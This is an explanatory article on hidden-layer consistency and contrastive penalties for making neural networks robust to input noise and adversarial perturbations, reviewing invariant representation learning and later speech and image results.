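# Contrastive and consistency penalties on the hidden layers of neural networks for robustness to input perturbations

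## What a penalty on hidden layers is meant to do

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sound recording, into an output, such as a label, by passing it through a chain of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list. The lists between the input and the output are the network's hidden representations. The input is $h_0 = x$, and the representation at layer $l$ is $h_l = f_l(h_{l-1})$. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, to make a loss (a measure of how wrong the outputs are) small on a set of examples.

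A perturbation is a change to the input that should leave the correct output unchanged, such as hiss behind a voice, dust on a lens or a few altered pixels. A network is robust if its output stays correct under such changes. Many networks that do very well on ordinary inputs are not robust. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used optimisation to search for the smallest change that would make an image classifier output a wrong label of their choice. For every network and every image they studied, they found a change that people could hardly see. An input perturbed on purpose to make a model fail is called an adversarial example.

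Adversarial perturbations are much more damaging than random ones of the same size. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, Szegedy and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero with adversarial distortions whose standard deviation was only about 0.06. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly. A method can therefore make a network tolerant of noise but do little against an attacker, so each kind of robustness needs its own evidence.

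The obvious remedy is to train on perturbed copies with the original label. If the copies are adversarial examples that the training procedure generates as it goes, this is adversarial training, which Silva and Najafirad (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, write as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)} \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(f(x+\delta), y)$$

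Here $\theta$ denotes the weights, $y$ the correct label and $\Delta$ the set of perturbations the attacker may use. Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with an attack algorithm. The trained network is therefore not guaranteed to resist a better attack.

Training on perturbed copies of the inputs constrains only the network's final output. In *Learning Noise-Invariant Representations for Robust Speech Recognition*, Liang, Huang and Lipton (2018) proposed the stronger condition that a clean recording and its noisy copy should share a representation inside the network as well as a label. Penalties on hidden layers add this condition to the training loss.

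### The general objective

Write $x'$ for the perturbed copy of $x$. Most of these methods minimise some version of

$$L = L_{\text{task}}(x,y) + \alpha\, L_{\text{task}}(x',y) + \sum_{l \in S} \lambda_l\, d\big(h_l(x),\, h_l(x')\big)$$

The task loss $L_{\text{task}}$ is the loss that training would minimise without the penalty. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. $S$ is the set of penalised layers, $d$ is a distance, and each weight $\lambda_l$ sets how much a mismatch at layer $l$ adds to the total loss. The sum over layers is the consistency penalty.

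Each training step takes a clean example, makes a perturbed copy, runs both through the same network, and keeps the activations at the layers in $S$. It then adds up the terms and changes the weights to reduce the total. This requires a second pass through the network for every example. The penalty is used only during training, so the trained network runs as fast as an ordinary one.

Methods differ almost entirely in their choice of $x'$, $S$ and $d$. Liang and colleagues add recorded background noise to speech and apply the penalty from a chosen layer upwards. The template also loosely fits methods that need no perturbed copy. *DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025) keeps the task loss and the weighted sum over layers, but its term at each layer measures the angle between the representation and the gradient of the loss with respect to that representation.

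### How a small change grows

One reason to intervene inside the network is that a layer can enlarge a difference between two inputs. A layer's gain is the size of the change in its output divided by the size of the change in its input. If a perturbation of size 0.1 passes through three layers with gains of 2, 3 and 1.5, it grows to 0.2, then 0.6, then 0.9. If every gain were 1.2, it would reach only 0.12, then 0.144, then about 0.17. Moderate reductions at each layer would therefore cut the final change by a factor of about five.

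The largest gain that a layer can show for any pair of inputs is its Lipschitz constant. For a linear layer, as *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) sets out, this is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. The usual nonlinearity, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and never increases a distance. The constants of successive layers therefore multiply:

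$$\|h_L(x+\delta) - h_L(x)\| \le \Big(\prod_{l=1}^{L} C_l\Big)\, \|\delta\|$$

Szegedy and colleagues computed such constants for AlexNet, an early image classifier with eight weight layers, and got values between 2.75 and 11. Their product, excluding the normalisation layers, is about 790,000. This is only an upper bound, so a large value does not show that adversarial examples exist, though, as the same paper notes, a small enough one rules them out.

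The upper bound can be far larger than any change that actually occurs, because each constant describes the worst direction for its own layer. The direction that layer 2 stretches most need not be the direction in which layer 1 has moved the representation. The bound also counts units that are inactive for a given input. For example, a small network can compute the absolute value of a number as $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$. Moving $x$ by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.1, so the true constant is 1. At most one of the two units is active for any given $x$, but multiplying layer constants counts both. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) shows that no choice of weights brings this kind of bound for the absolute value below 2.

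The gap becomes very large in deep networks. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, trained a small classifier on two-dimensional data, where they could sample the whole input space densely. The product bound was 389, and the estimate from dense sampling was 144. For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, the product bound exceeded the lower bound they measured on real images by about 40 orders of magnitude. They add that vision transformers have no finite bound of this type, because attention layers multiply parts of the input with each other. In the three-layer example, the output can change by at most 0.9, but the actual change might be 0.3, or less than the original 0.1.

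How much a perturbation grows through the layers therefore has to be measured. *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019) followed random and adversarial perturbations of equal size through a residual network, in which each block adds its output to its input, and found that the adversarial ones grew faster. In the network's third stage, the random perturbations shrank, while the adversarial ones grew sharply towards the end, where they aligned with the direction that the last block stretches most. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (2019) found a similar difference in VGG-16, another image classifier. The effect of an attack increased layer by layer, while the effect of random noise peaked at the third layer.

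Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) made the broadest measurement in *A Few Large Shifts*, comparing clean images with altered copies across 12 combinations of dataset and model. They first recorded how much the effect of harmless alterations (crops, flips, random noise) changes in size from each layer to the next. The change exceeded this reference in at least one step in 87.5% of the attacked pairs and 3.6% of the harmless ones. On average, a single step accounted for about 70% of the total amplification under attack. On this evidence, the effect of an attack does grow through the layers, but unevenly. Yun and colleagues present the pattern as a hypothesis that depends on the setting, and some attacked images stayed within the harmless range at every layer.

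A consistency penalty reduces the distance between hidden-layer activations on clean and perturbed inputs for the perturbations generated during training. It does not bound the largest change in activations that the weights allow. A network can therefore match its noisy training pairs almost perfectly and still greatly amplify a perturbation in a direction that training did not cover.

### Shrinkage and collapse

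A low penalty may not be evidence of robustness, even on the training pairs. Suppose a layer produces the representation $h$, and the next layer multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$. If we halve $h$, by halving the weights and biases that produce it, and double $W$, the product $(2W)(h/2)$ still equals $Wh$. The network's output is therefore unchanged for every input, and any attack that worked before still works. But the distance between the clean and perturbed representations has halved, and a squared distance has fallen to a quarter, for example from 0.36 to 0.09. Training can repeat this rescaling until the penalty is negligible.

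Liang and colleagues saw this problem and added a second term to the squared distance:

$$d = \gamma\, \|h_l(x) - h_l(x')\|^2 - \lambda\, \frac{h_l(x) \cdot h_l(x')}{\|h_l(x)\|\, \|h_l(x')\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Shrinking all the representations therefore does not improve it. Used alone, it would let the clean and noisy representations differ greatly in length, so the penalty also includes the squared distance.

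A penalty based on cosine similarity does not prevent collapse, in which the layer produces the same vector for every input, so clean and perturbed copies match perfectly in both length and direction. *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, a 2020 study of training without labels, reports an example. The method trains a network to give matching outputs for two altered versions of an image, and it normally uses a stop-gradient, which treats one of the two outputs as a fixed target during each update. When the experimenters removed only the stop-gradient, the loss quickly reached its minimum of −1, the outputs became constant, and accuracy on the thousand-class ImageNet dataset was 0.1%, the level of guessing.

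Training on labels as well gives a network some protection against collapse. If a hidden layer is constant, every later layer is constant too, and with ten equally common classes the cross-entropy cannot then fall below $\ln 10$, about 2.30. Total collapse therefore increases the combined loss unless the penalty weights are very large. But losing detail that makes no difference to the training labels does not increase the loss, even if that detail matters on other data.

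### Contrastive losses

Another protection against collapse is to require that different inputs keep different representations. A contrastive loss pulls the two representations in a positive pair together and pushes the two in a negative pair apart. For robustness, the positive pair is typically a clean input and its perturbed copy, and the negatives come from other inputs. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) gives the push between unrelated inputs as the reason contrastive methods do not collapse.

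The most common such loss is InfoNCE, which *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced as a classification problem: given one positive and a number of negatives, pick out the positive. Current versions, such as the one in *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026), use cosine similarity $s$ and a temperature $\tau$:

$$L_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\ln \frac{e^{s_0/\tau}}{e^{s_0/\tau} + e^{s_1/\tau} + \dots + e^{s_K/\tau}}$$

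Here $s_0$ is the similarity between the clean representation and its positive partner, and $s_1, \dots, s_K$ are its similarities to the $K$ negatives. Take a positive with similarity 0.9, two negatives with similarities 0.1 and 0, and a temperature of 0.5. The exponentials are $e^{1.8} \approx 6.05$, $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$ and $e^0 = 1$. The positive's share of the total is $6.05/8.27 \approx 0.73$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, about 0.31. Collapse, which gets a perfect score under a pure consistency penalty, makes all three similarities 1, so the share falls to one third and the loss rises to $\ln 3$, about 1.10. A lower temperature exaggerates differences in similarity. The first three similarities give a loss of about 0.62 at a temperature of 1 and almost zero at 0.1.

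InfoNCE rewards a positive pair for being closer than the negatives, even if the pair itself is not close. For example, if the positive similarity drops to 0.5 while both negative similarities move to −0.5, the loss at temperature 0.5 falls to about 0.24, even though the clean input and its perturbed copy have drifted apart. A falling contrastive loss is therefore weak evidence that a layer has become less sensitive to perturbations.

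The triplet loss puts the same idea in terms of distances. *FaceNet* (2015) uses it for face recognition, with an anchor $a$ (a picture of some person), a positive $p$ (another picture of that person) and a negative $n$ (a picture of somebody else), all scaled to length 1:

$$L_{\text{triplet}} = \max\big(0,\ \|a-p\|^2 - \|a-n\|^2 + m\big)$$

The loss is zero when the negative is farther away than the positive by at least the margin $m$. For vectors of length 1 the squared distance is $2 - 2s$, so the similarities 0.9 and 0.1 from the example become squared distances of 0.2 and 1.8. With a margin of 0.5 the loss is zero, so this triplet no longer affects training. A harder negative, with similarity 0.8 and squared distance 0.4, would give a loss of 0.3. Under collapse the loss equals the margin. Since most random triplets are easy, much of the work in *FaceNet* goes into selecting hard ones.

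If a contrastive loss treats every other input as a negative, two photographs of cats form a negative pair, and the loss pushes their representations apart even though a classifier should keep them close. Methods that use labels can avoid this by drawing negatives only from other classes.

A contrastive loss can include adversarial examples without being a defence. In *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples*, Ho and Vasconcelos (2020) train on perturbations generated to maximise the contrastive loss, but their stated aim is better features for later classification, and they explicitly set robustness to attacks aside.

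A contractive penalty, not to be confused with a contrastive one, is a loss on the size of a layer's derivatives, the rates at which its outputs change as the input changes. It doesn't require a perturbed copy or a negative example, and for very small perturbations it is closely related to the consistency penalty. The network can also lower this penalty by shrinking the representation, since halving a representation halves its derivatives.

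### One layer or several

The clean and perturbed representations never match exactly at any layer. If they did, every later layer would match too, and penalties on those layers would be zero and could be left out. Liang and colleagues say they continue the penalty through the rest of the network because representations that are close at one layer can move apart again later. For example, gains of 3 and 1.5 would turn a remaining distance of 0.05 into 0.225. Measurements by Yun and colleagues indicate that a single step can cause most of this growth, and a penalty that ends before that step does not act on it directly.

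The argument against forcing early layers to match is that they need detail that later layers discard. An early layer of an image classifier detects edges and patches of contrast. Speckle produces real edges and contrast in the image, and a detector that ignored them would probably miss faint edges in clean images too. To tell speckle from the edges of objects, a network has to compare the outputs of many such detectors, which takes further layers. Forcing clean and noisy activations to match before then may destroy information that later layers would have used to remove the noise. The 2019 results on VGG-16 fit this account, because if sensitivity to random noise peaks at the third layer, later layers are already dampening it without any penalty.

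Early layers may also have little to correct. In *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024) projected the hidden representations of two image classifiers onto two-dimensional maps. At each layer they counted how often an attacked image lay closer to its clean original than the original lay to any clean image of another class. This held for nearly all pairs in the first layers and almost none in the last. In one network, the share dropped markedly at an early layer and then recovered before the final decline. Such maps distort distances, so the counts are only a rough guide, but the recovery suggests that divergence at an early layer does not always persist.

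Direct evidence on which layers matter is mixed. Lin and colleagues found that applying their alignment penalty to the first layer gave most of the benefit, with smaller gains from deeper layers. Szegedy and colleagues generated adversarial examples separately for each layer's output and trained the layers above on them. Examples for the higher layers seemed to them considerably more useful than those for the input or the lower layers, though they offered this as an initial observation. The penalties differ and the networks were small, so neither result is strong evidence about large models. Neither study tested matching clean and perturbed pairs.

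### How to tell whether it worked

Papers on robustness often report a network's clean accuracy, which is the percentage of inputs it classifies correctly without an attack. They also report its robust accuracy, the percentage it classifies correctly under a specified attack and a specified limit, or budget, on the size of the perturbation. For images, the budget is often 8/255 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Valentim and colleagues examined two undefended networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. The networks had clean accuracies of about 95% and 94%, but robust accuracies near zero.

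Robust accuracy is only as informative as the attack behind it. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each pixel whether raising or lowering it increases the loss, and moves every pixel by the full budget $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

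Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and pulls the result back whenever it exceeds the budget. It is usually much stronger than FGSM, so results against FGSM alone are weak evidence that a defence works. AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks for re-testing claimed defences, combines variants of PGD that adjust their step size automatically with attacks that use only the network's outputs.

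Evaluations include attacks that use only the network's outputs because of gradient masking. A defence can make the gradient useless to an attacker, for instance by flattening the loss very close to each input, without removing adversarial examples slightly farther away. FGSM and PGD rely on the gradient, so they then fail to find these examples, and robust accuracy looks high. Any penalty that smooths a network around its training data can have this effect, so a gain against gradient-based attacks alone is weak evidence of robustness.

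An adaptive attack goes further by using knowledge of the defence. Yun and colleagues tested their detector of adversarial examples with both kinds of check. They set the detector to flag 5% of clean inputs and counted the system as beaten only when the classifier was wrong and the detector missed the attack. Against an attack that used only the classifier's outputs and no gradients, the system held up on 97.6% of images. They then ran PGD at the same budget of 8/255, with an objective that rewarded misclassification and a low detector score together, and the figure fell to between 21% and 23%. Against a defence that matches hidden representations, an adaptive attack would search for inputs that drive those representations apart, either at the penalised layers or at the others.

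## Matching clean and noisy inputs layer by layer in speech and image models

In *Invariant Representations for Noisy Speech Recognition* (2016), Serdyuk, Audhkhasi and colleagues tried to remove traces of noise from a speech recogniser's hidden representations. They attached a second classifier to the fourth layer and trained it to tell noisy recordings from clean ones, while training the layers below to make it fail. With one type of noise in the training data, this cut the average word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken) from 18.14% to 16.36%. With all six types, it made almost no difference, giving 12.62% compared with 12.60% for ordinary training on the same data.

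Such a classifier compares noisy and clean recordings only as groups, whereas Liang and colleagues' method, invariant representation learning (IRL), compares each recording with its own noisy copy.

### Where IRL applies the penalty

The recogniser of Liang and colleagues has two parts. An encoder of four layers turns the audio into a sequence of vectors. A decoder, also with four layers, reads those vectors and writes the transcript one character at a time. The training procedure makes each noisy copy by adding a random snippet of music, speech or everyday noise at a random volume. The loss is the sum of the clean task loss, the noisy task loss and the penalty

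$$L_d = \sum_{l=e}^{L} d\big(h_l(x),\, h_l(x')\big)$$

where $e$ is the encoder's output layer and $d$ is the squared distance minus the cosine similarity, each multiplied by its own weight. The version called IRL-E keeps only the term for $l = e$. IRL-C (C for cumulative) adds the same term for every later layer. Liang and colleagues use both terms because the squared distance alone rewards shrinking and the cosine alone ignores length. They tried weights from 0.001 to 100 and settled on 0.01 for both.

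Each layer produces one vector per time step. The method joins these into one long vector before computing the cosine, so time steps with large activations affect the result more than those with small ones.

The encoder's output is a natural place for a single penalty, because the decoder gets its information about the recording from there. After training with either IRL-E or IRL-C, clean and noisy representations were close but not identical at that layer. They then drifted apart again through the decoder with IRL-E but stayed close with IRL-C.

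### Why matching activations limits derivatives

IRL compares two separate inputs, but it behaves like a contractive penalty when the noise is small. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Invariant representation learning for robust deep networks* using a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives at that point.

Suppose $x' = x + \xi$, where the noise $\xi$ is small, averages zero and does not depend on $x$. Let $J_l$ be the Jacobian of layer $l$, the matrix of derivatives of the layer's outputs with respect to the input. To first order,

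$$h_l(x + \xi) \approx h_l(x) + J_l\, \xi$$

Subtracting $h_l(x)$ from both sides and taking the squared length gives

$$\|h_l(x+\xi) - h_l(x)\|^2 \approx \|J_l\, \xi\|^2 = \xi^\top J_l^\top J_l\, \xi$$

The error in this step is of third order in the size of the noise. Now average over the noise. The Jacobian does not depend on $\xi$, so only the products $\xi_i \xi_k$ vary. Because the noise has mean zero, their averages are the entries of its covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

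$$\mathbb{E}\, \|h_l(x+\xi) - h_l(x)\|^2 \approx \mathrm{tr}\big(J_l\, \Sigma\, J_l^\top\big)$$

If the noise is independent across input components and has the same variance $\eta^2$ in each, then $\Sigma = \eta^2 I$, and the right-hand side becomes $\eta^2 \|J_l\|_F^2$, where $\|J_l\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian. For example, if a layer computes $(3x_1, x_2)$ and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average squared distance is $0.01 \times (9 + 1) = 0.1$. Penalising several layers adds one such term per layer.

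Training on noisy copies without a distance penalty has a related smoothing effect, but only at the output. Applying the same kind of expansion to the noisy task loss yields a penalty on the gradients of the log-probabilities that the network assigns to the labels. The distance terms extend this smoothing to the hidden layers.

The cosine term works out similarly. To second order, the cosine similarity is

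$$1 - \frac{\|P J_l\, \xi\|^2}{2\, \|h_l(x)\|^2}$$

where $P$ removes the part of the change that points along $h_l(x)$. The cosine term therefore penalises changes in direction relative to the length of the representation.

On a CIFAR-10 network, Salazar and colleagues measured smaller Jacobians after IRL than after ordinary training or augmentation, as the derivation predicts. But the penalty averages over the directions in which the noise varies, while an attacker can choose the direction to which the layer is most sensitive. In the extreme case, where a layer responds to only one direction in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR images, an attack along that direction moves the representation about 55 times (the square root of 3,072) as far as random noise of the same length typically does.

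The assumption of small noise is also doubtful for speech. The noise in the LibriSpeech experiments averaged 12 decibels below the speech, or about a quarter of its amplitude. The derivation explains what the penalty does near each training example, but it is much less reliable for predicting what happens under loud noise or an echo.

### The results on LibriSpeech

Liang and colleagues compared their two versions with four alternatives on LibriSpeech, a collection of about 1,000 hours of read English, using identical networks. The alternatives were training on clean speech alone; ordinary augmentation, which trains on clean and noisy recordings without a distance penalty; a noise classifier like that of Serdyuk and colleagues; and logit pairing, which applies the same distance penalty only to the logits, the raw scores from which the network computes its output probabilities. They measured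 the character error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra characters.

| Training method | Clean speech | Harder speakers | Training-type noise, 6 dB | Overlapping speech, 6 dB | Room reverberation | Telephone quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech only | 6.5% | 18.1% | 27.8% | 91.5% | 24.1% | 14.2% |
| Augmentation | 6.4% | 17.5% | 10.8% | 32.0% | 21.0% | 12.2% |
| Noise classifier | 6.5% | 17.6% | 16.5% | 67.7% | 28.3% | 21.3% |
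| Logit pairing | 5.1% | 14.8% | 8.7% | 33.0% | 47.6% | 10.3% |
| IRL-E | 3.5% | 11.2% | 6.0% | 16.4% | 18.0% | 7.1% |
| IRL-C | 3.3% | 11.0% | 5.7% | 14.1% | 13.8% | 6.4% |

The last three columns show conditions that the training noise did not include. IRL-C had the lowest error in every column. The gap between logit pairing and IRL-C was widest under reverberation, where logit pairing had an error rate of 47.6%, about twice that of the network trained without noise, and IRL-C had 13.8%. Training the network to match outputs under added background noise evidently did not make it robust to reverberation.

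Surprisingly, adding the penalty nearly halved the error on clean speech, while augmentation alone hardly changed it. IRL must therefore act partly as a general regulariser, keeping the network from fitting accidents of the training set. Liang and colleagues tested the simplest version of this explanation, that smaller activations alone were responsible. They trained on noisy data with a penalty that pushed the encoder's outputs towards zero, and the results were nearly identical to those of augmentation alone.

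They trained each model five times and kept the run that did best on a separate development set of harder speakers. They did this for every method, so the comparison is fair, but they do not report how much the runs varied. The 0.2-point difference between IRL-E and IRL-C on clean speech could be due to chance. IRL-C also did better in the other conditions, but those tests used the same trained networks, so they are not independent repetitions.

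The recognisers also worked without a language model, a separate component that corrects transcripts by scoring how plausible different word sequences are. A language model might have corrected some of the errors that IRL removed.

### Weaker results on images, text and other speech

Salazar and colleagues then tried IRL in other settings. They trained a Wide ResNet-28-10, a 28-layer residual network, on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They added noise by randomly changing brightness, contrast and colour, and applied the penalty to the last four blocks and the logits. For text, they trained networks to predict the next word after replacing a fifth of the preceding words with blanks. They also repeated the speech experiment on recordings of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*.

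Their design separates steps that the LibriSpeech experiment combined. One network trains only on noisy copies, another on each clean example together with its noisy copy, and a third on the same pairs with the distance penalty added. Lower scores are better on every measure. The measure for text is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among.

| Test | No noise in training | Noisy copies only | Pairs | Pairs and penalty |
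|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean images | 3.73% | 3.79% | 3.66% | 3.60% |
| CIFAR-10, training-type noise | 5.43% | 4.67% | 4.55% | 4.46% |
| CIFAR-10, unseen colour noise | 9.24% | 9.48% | 9.50% | 8.90% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM at strength 0.2 | 40.62% | 42.58% | 42.94% | 48.43% |
| CIFAR-100, clean images | 18.77% | 18.68% | 18.30% | 17.64% |
| Penn Treebank text, perplexity | 77.5 | 75.3 | 76.7 | 71.8 |
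| WikiText-2 text, perplexity | 92.1 | 92.3 | 93.8 | 88.6 |
| *Wall Street Journal*, clean speech | 11.2% | – | 13.0% | 12.3% |
| *Wall Street Journal*, overlapping speech | 130.0% | – | 83.5% | 58.3% |

The gains on images are small. On CIFAR-10, the full procedure lowered clean error by 0.13 percentage points, or 13 of the 10,000 test images, and the results include no measure of variation between runs.

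Under FGSM the method backfired. The attacked error rose from 40.62% to 48.43%, and most of the rise came with the distance penalty, since pairs alone gave 42.94%. On CIFAR-100, at strength 0.1, the three networks that had trained with noise all had errors close to 57.6%, against 55.87% without noise, so there the penalty itself did no further damage. In neither case did matching representations under ordinary noise protect against an attack. (The strengths refer to rescaled images, so they are not comparable with a budget such as 8/255.)

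IRL gave mixed results when the noisy copies were made with FGSM, which turned it into a form of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, IRL had a lower clean error than standard adversarial training, 4.55% against 4.92%, and a slightly lower error under weak FGSM, 4.63% against 4.79%, but a higher error on unseen colour noise, 10.32% against 9.42%. On CIFAR-100, IRL lowered the clean error from 23.83% to 22.49% but raised the error under strong FGSM from 83.46% to 88.63%. Training on pairs without the penalty gave lower errors than IRL on both CIFAR-100 tests.

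These results are not good evidence about robustness to stronger attacks, because Salazar and colleagues did not test PGD. The CIFAR-10 network trained with standard adversarial training also made fewer errors on weakly attacked images than on clean ones, which they interpreted as overfitting to the attack.

Outside LibriSpeech, the benefit was clearest on text. When the noise replaced words with blanks, pairing did not help, but the penalty lowered perplexity by about five points on both Penn Treebank and WikiText-2. When the noise replaced words with random other words, IRL still helped on Penn Treebank, with a perplexity of 74.4, but its perplexity on WikiText-2 was 93.7, worse than training without noise.

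The *Wall Street Journal* results are the strongest evidence against the method, because the task is so similar to the one on which it had done best. IRL raised the character error rate from 11.2% to 12.3% on clean speech and from 70.0% to 73.0% on telephone-quality speech, though it helped a great deal with overlapping speech. Salazar and colleagues say the method was less effective here with the same parameters. Separate tuning might have helped, but the large gains on LibriSpeech do not seem to transfer automatically.

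The distance penalty needs no labels, so it can also use unlabelled data. When only 4,000 CIFAR-10 images were labelled, applying the penalty to the other 46,000 lowered the error from 21.5% to 18.2%. On CIFAR-100, the same procedure lowered the error only from 60.7% to 59.7%.

### Pairing, the penalty and the extra layers

Salazar and colleagues' LibriSpeech results help separate the gain from showing the network pairs from the gain from penalising more layers. Augmentation already trained the network on both clean and noisy recordings, and they list its results as those of paired training. On that reading, paired data lowered clean error by 0.1 points, the penalty at the encoder's output lowered it by a further 2.9, and penalising the decoder layers lowered it by another 0.2. Under overlapping speech, the same three steps lowered error by 59.5, 15.6 and 2.3 points. The decoder layers contributed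 the largest share only under reverberation, at 4.2 points, compared with 3.1 for the paired data and 3.0 for the encoder penalty.

In the image results, pairing accounts for a larger share of the gain, though the total gain is much smaller. Training on pairs rather than noisy copies alone contributes 0.13 of the 0.19 points gained on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.38 of the 1.04 on CIFAR-100. This change also brings clean images back into training, so these figures may overstate the value of pairing itself. Salazar and colleagues did not vary the number of penalised layers.

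Training on noisy data may produce some of the penalty's effect by itself. Salazar and colleagues found that augmentation alone brought clean and noisy representations closer together on CIFAR-10, and IRL brought them closer still. *What does a network layer hear?* (2019) describes a similar effect in speech, using a second network trained to reconstruct the audio from a recogniser's hidden layers. When the recogniser had trained on noisy speech, the reconstruction from its first recurrent layer no longer contained the added noise.

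Another weakness of the comparison between IRL-E and IRL-C is that each additional layer adds a penalty at full weight, so IRL-C's total penalty is stronger as well as covering more layers. Hu, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *Dual-Path Style Learning for End-to-End Noise-Robust Speech Recognition*, avoided this by averaging the penalty over the chosen layers. They worked with very noisy radio speech and a twelve-layer encoder. Their penalty compares how strongly each pair of units is active together over the whole recording, so it does not require the two versions to match moment by moment.

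Adding a clean path to training, without any matching, lowered the word error rate from 46.2% to 44.1%. Matching only the first three encoder layers lowered it to 43.9%, and matching the first six lowered it to 43.4%. Matching the last three worked slightly better than matching the first six, at 43.3%, and matching the last six gave 42.7%. Matching all twelve gave the lowest error rate, 42.4%.

Matching the upper half of the encoder provides 1.4 of the 1.7 points. This fits the argument that early layers still need the detail that distinguishes noise from speech, though matching them did no harm. Matching the decoder's outputs as well lowered the error to 41.3%, so here matching the hidden layers and matching the outputs each reduced the error.

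In *DASH*, Baik, Shin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on a modern recogniser with 17 encoder layers. A student network receives noisy audio, and a teacher network receives the clean version. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's past weights. At layers 6, 11 and 17, each representation becomes probabilities over 512 typical sound patterns, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's. A stop-gradient keeps the teacher's side fixed. After this stage, which needs no transcripts, the researchers train the recogniser on labelled speech as usual.

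With a frozen teacher, matching several layers gave word error rates of 2.05% on clean speech and 4.30% on harder speakers. Matching only the last layer gave 2.10% and 4.45%, and skipping the matching stage gave 2.14% and 4.40%. Baik and colleagues call multi-layer matching indispensable. It did give the lowest error rates, but by at most 0.15 percentage points, and they do not report repeated runs.

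The method's advantage under noise was also modest. With white noise as loud as the speech, its error was 10.27%, compared with 10.89% for ordinary training on noisy speech. The matching stage used about 3,230 hours of additional unlabelled audio, which may account for part of the improvement. Using noise only in the matching stage gave an error of 11.89%, so matching did not replace noisy labelled data.

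This evidence suggests that one penalty at a late layer gives most of the benefit on ordinary test speech, and that penalizing more layers usually adds a little. The added benefit was large only for reverberation on LibriSpeech, and that result comes from a single selected run of each version.

*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) applies multi-layer matching to adversarial perturbations of speech. Because activations differ in size from layer to layer, the method divides each layer's distance by a scale fixed beforehand on clean recordings.

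### What later speech recognisers kept

Much later work in speech still matched two versions of a recording, but at the network's output. In *CR-CTC*, Yao, Kang and colleagues (2024) mask random stretches of time and bands of frequency in two copies of a recording, then penalise differences between the two copies in the probabilities that the network gives each possible piece of text at each moment. On LibriSpeech, word error rate fell from 2.51% to 2.12% on clean speech and from 6.02% to 4.62% on harder speakers. They halved the batch size and the number of training epochs to make up for the second pass. Heavier masking without the penalty made the baseline worse, so the extra masking does not explain the gain.

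The baseline of Yao and colleagues, which has no consistency penalty, gets 2.51% of *words* wrong on clean speech. In 2018, IRL-C got 3.3% of *characters* wrong on the same test set, and a single wrong character is enough to make a word wrong. The recogniser whose error IRL halved was therefore weak by later standards, and there is no reason to expect a similar reduction in a strong one.

Matching outputs may still be useful despite the poor results of logit pairing in 2018. However, Yao and colleagues did not compare it with matching hidden layers or test added noise. *Align-Consistency* (2026) extends Yao and colleagues' penalty to recognisers that refine a transcript in several steps, and applies it at each step. *EchoDistill* (2026) trains audio language models on noisy recordings to match the output probabilities they produce for clean ones. In one comparison, this raised accuracy on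 noisy audio from 59.33% to 62.94%, while ordinary training on noisy data reached 60.31%. Accuracy on clean audio also rose by one point, though the gains varied between models and subject areas.

Other researchers still match hidden representations, often at just one or two layers. In *Listen Like a Teacher*, Tripathi, Menon and colleagues (2025) train a noisy-speech version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, to match a clean-speech teacher's last encoder layer, last decoder layer and decoder attention patterns. In its review of earlier work, *Reducing Linguistic Hallucination in LM-Based Speech Enhancement via Noise-Invariant Acoustic-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that RobustDistiller matches selected intermediate layers, while PASE uses only the final layer of a clean-speech teacher as its target.

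Whisper also became robust without any such penalty, which raises a more basic doubt about whether one is needed. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of varied recordings from the internet. In *Whisper-AT*, Gong, Khurana and colleagues (2023) froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its hidden layers to recognise 50 kinds of background sound. The classifier was right 87.0% of the time using only the last encoder layer. Whisper's hidden layers kept more of this information than those of less robust recognisers, and Whisper tended to be most robust to the kinds of sound that the classifier could identify. Gong and colleagues conclude that Whisper encodes the type of noise and then transcribes the speech based on it.

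The classifier's sound clips contained no speech, so this experiment does not measure how far noise moves the representation of a spoken sentence. However, it casts serious doubt on the claim that a robust recogniser must discard the noise. Gong and colleagues still consider invariance a practical goal when training data are scarce or unlabelled.

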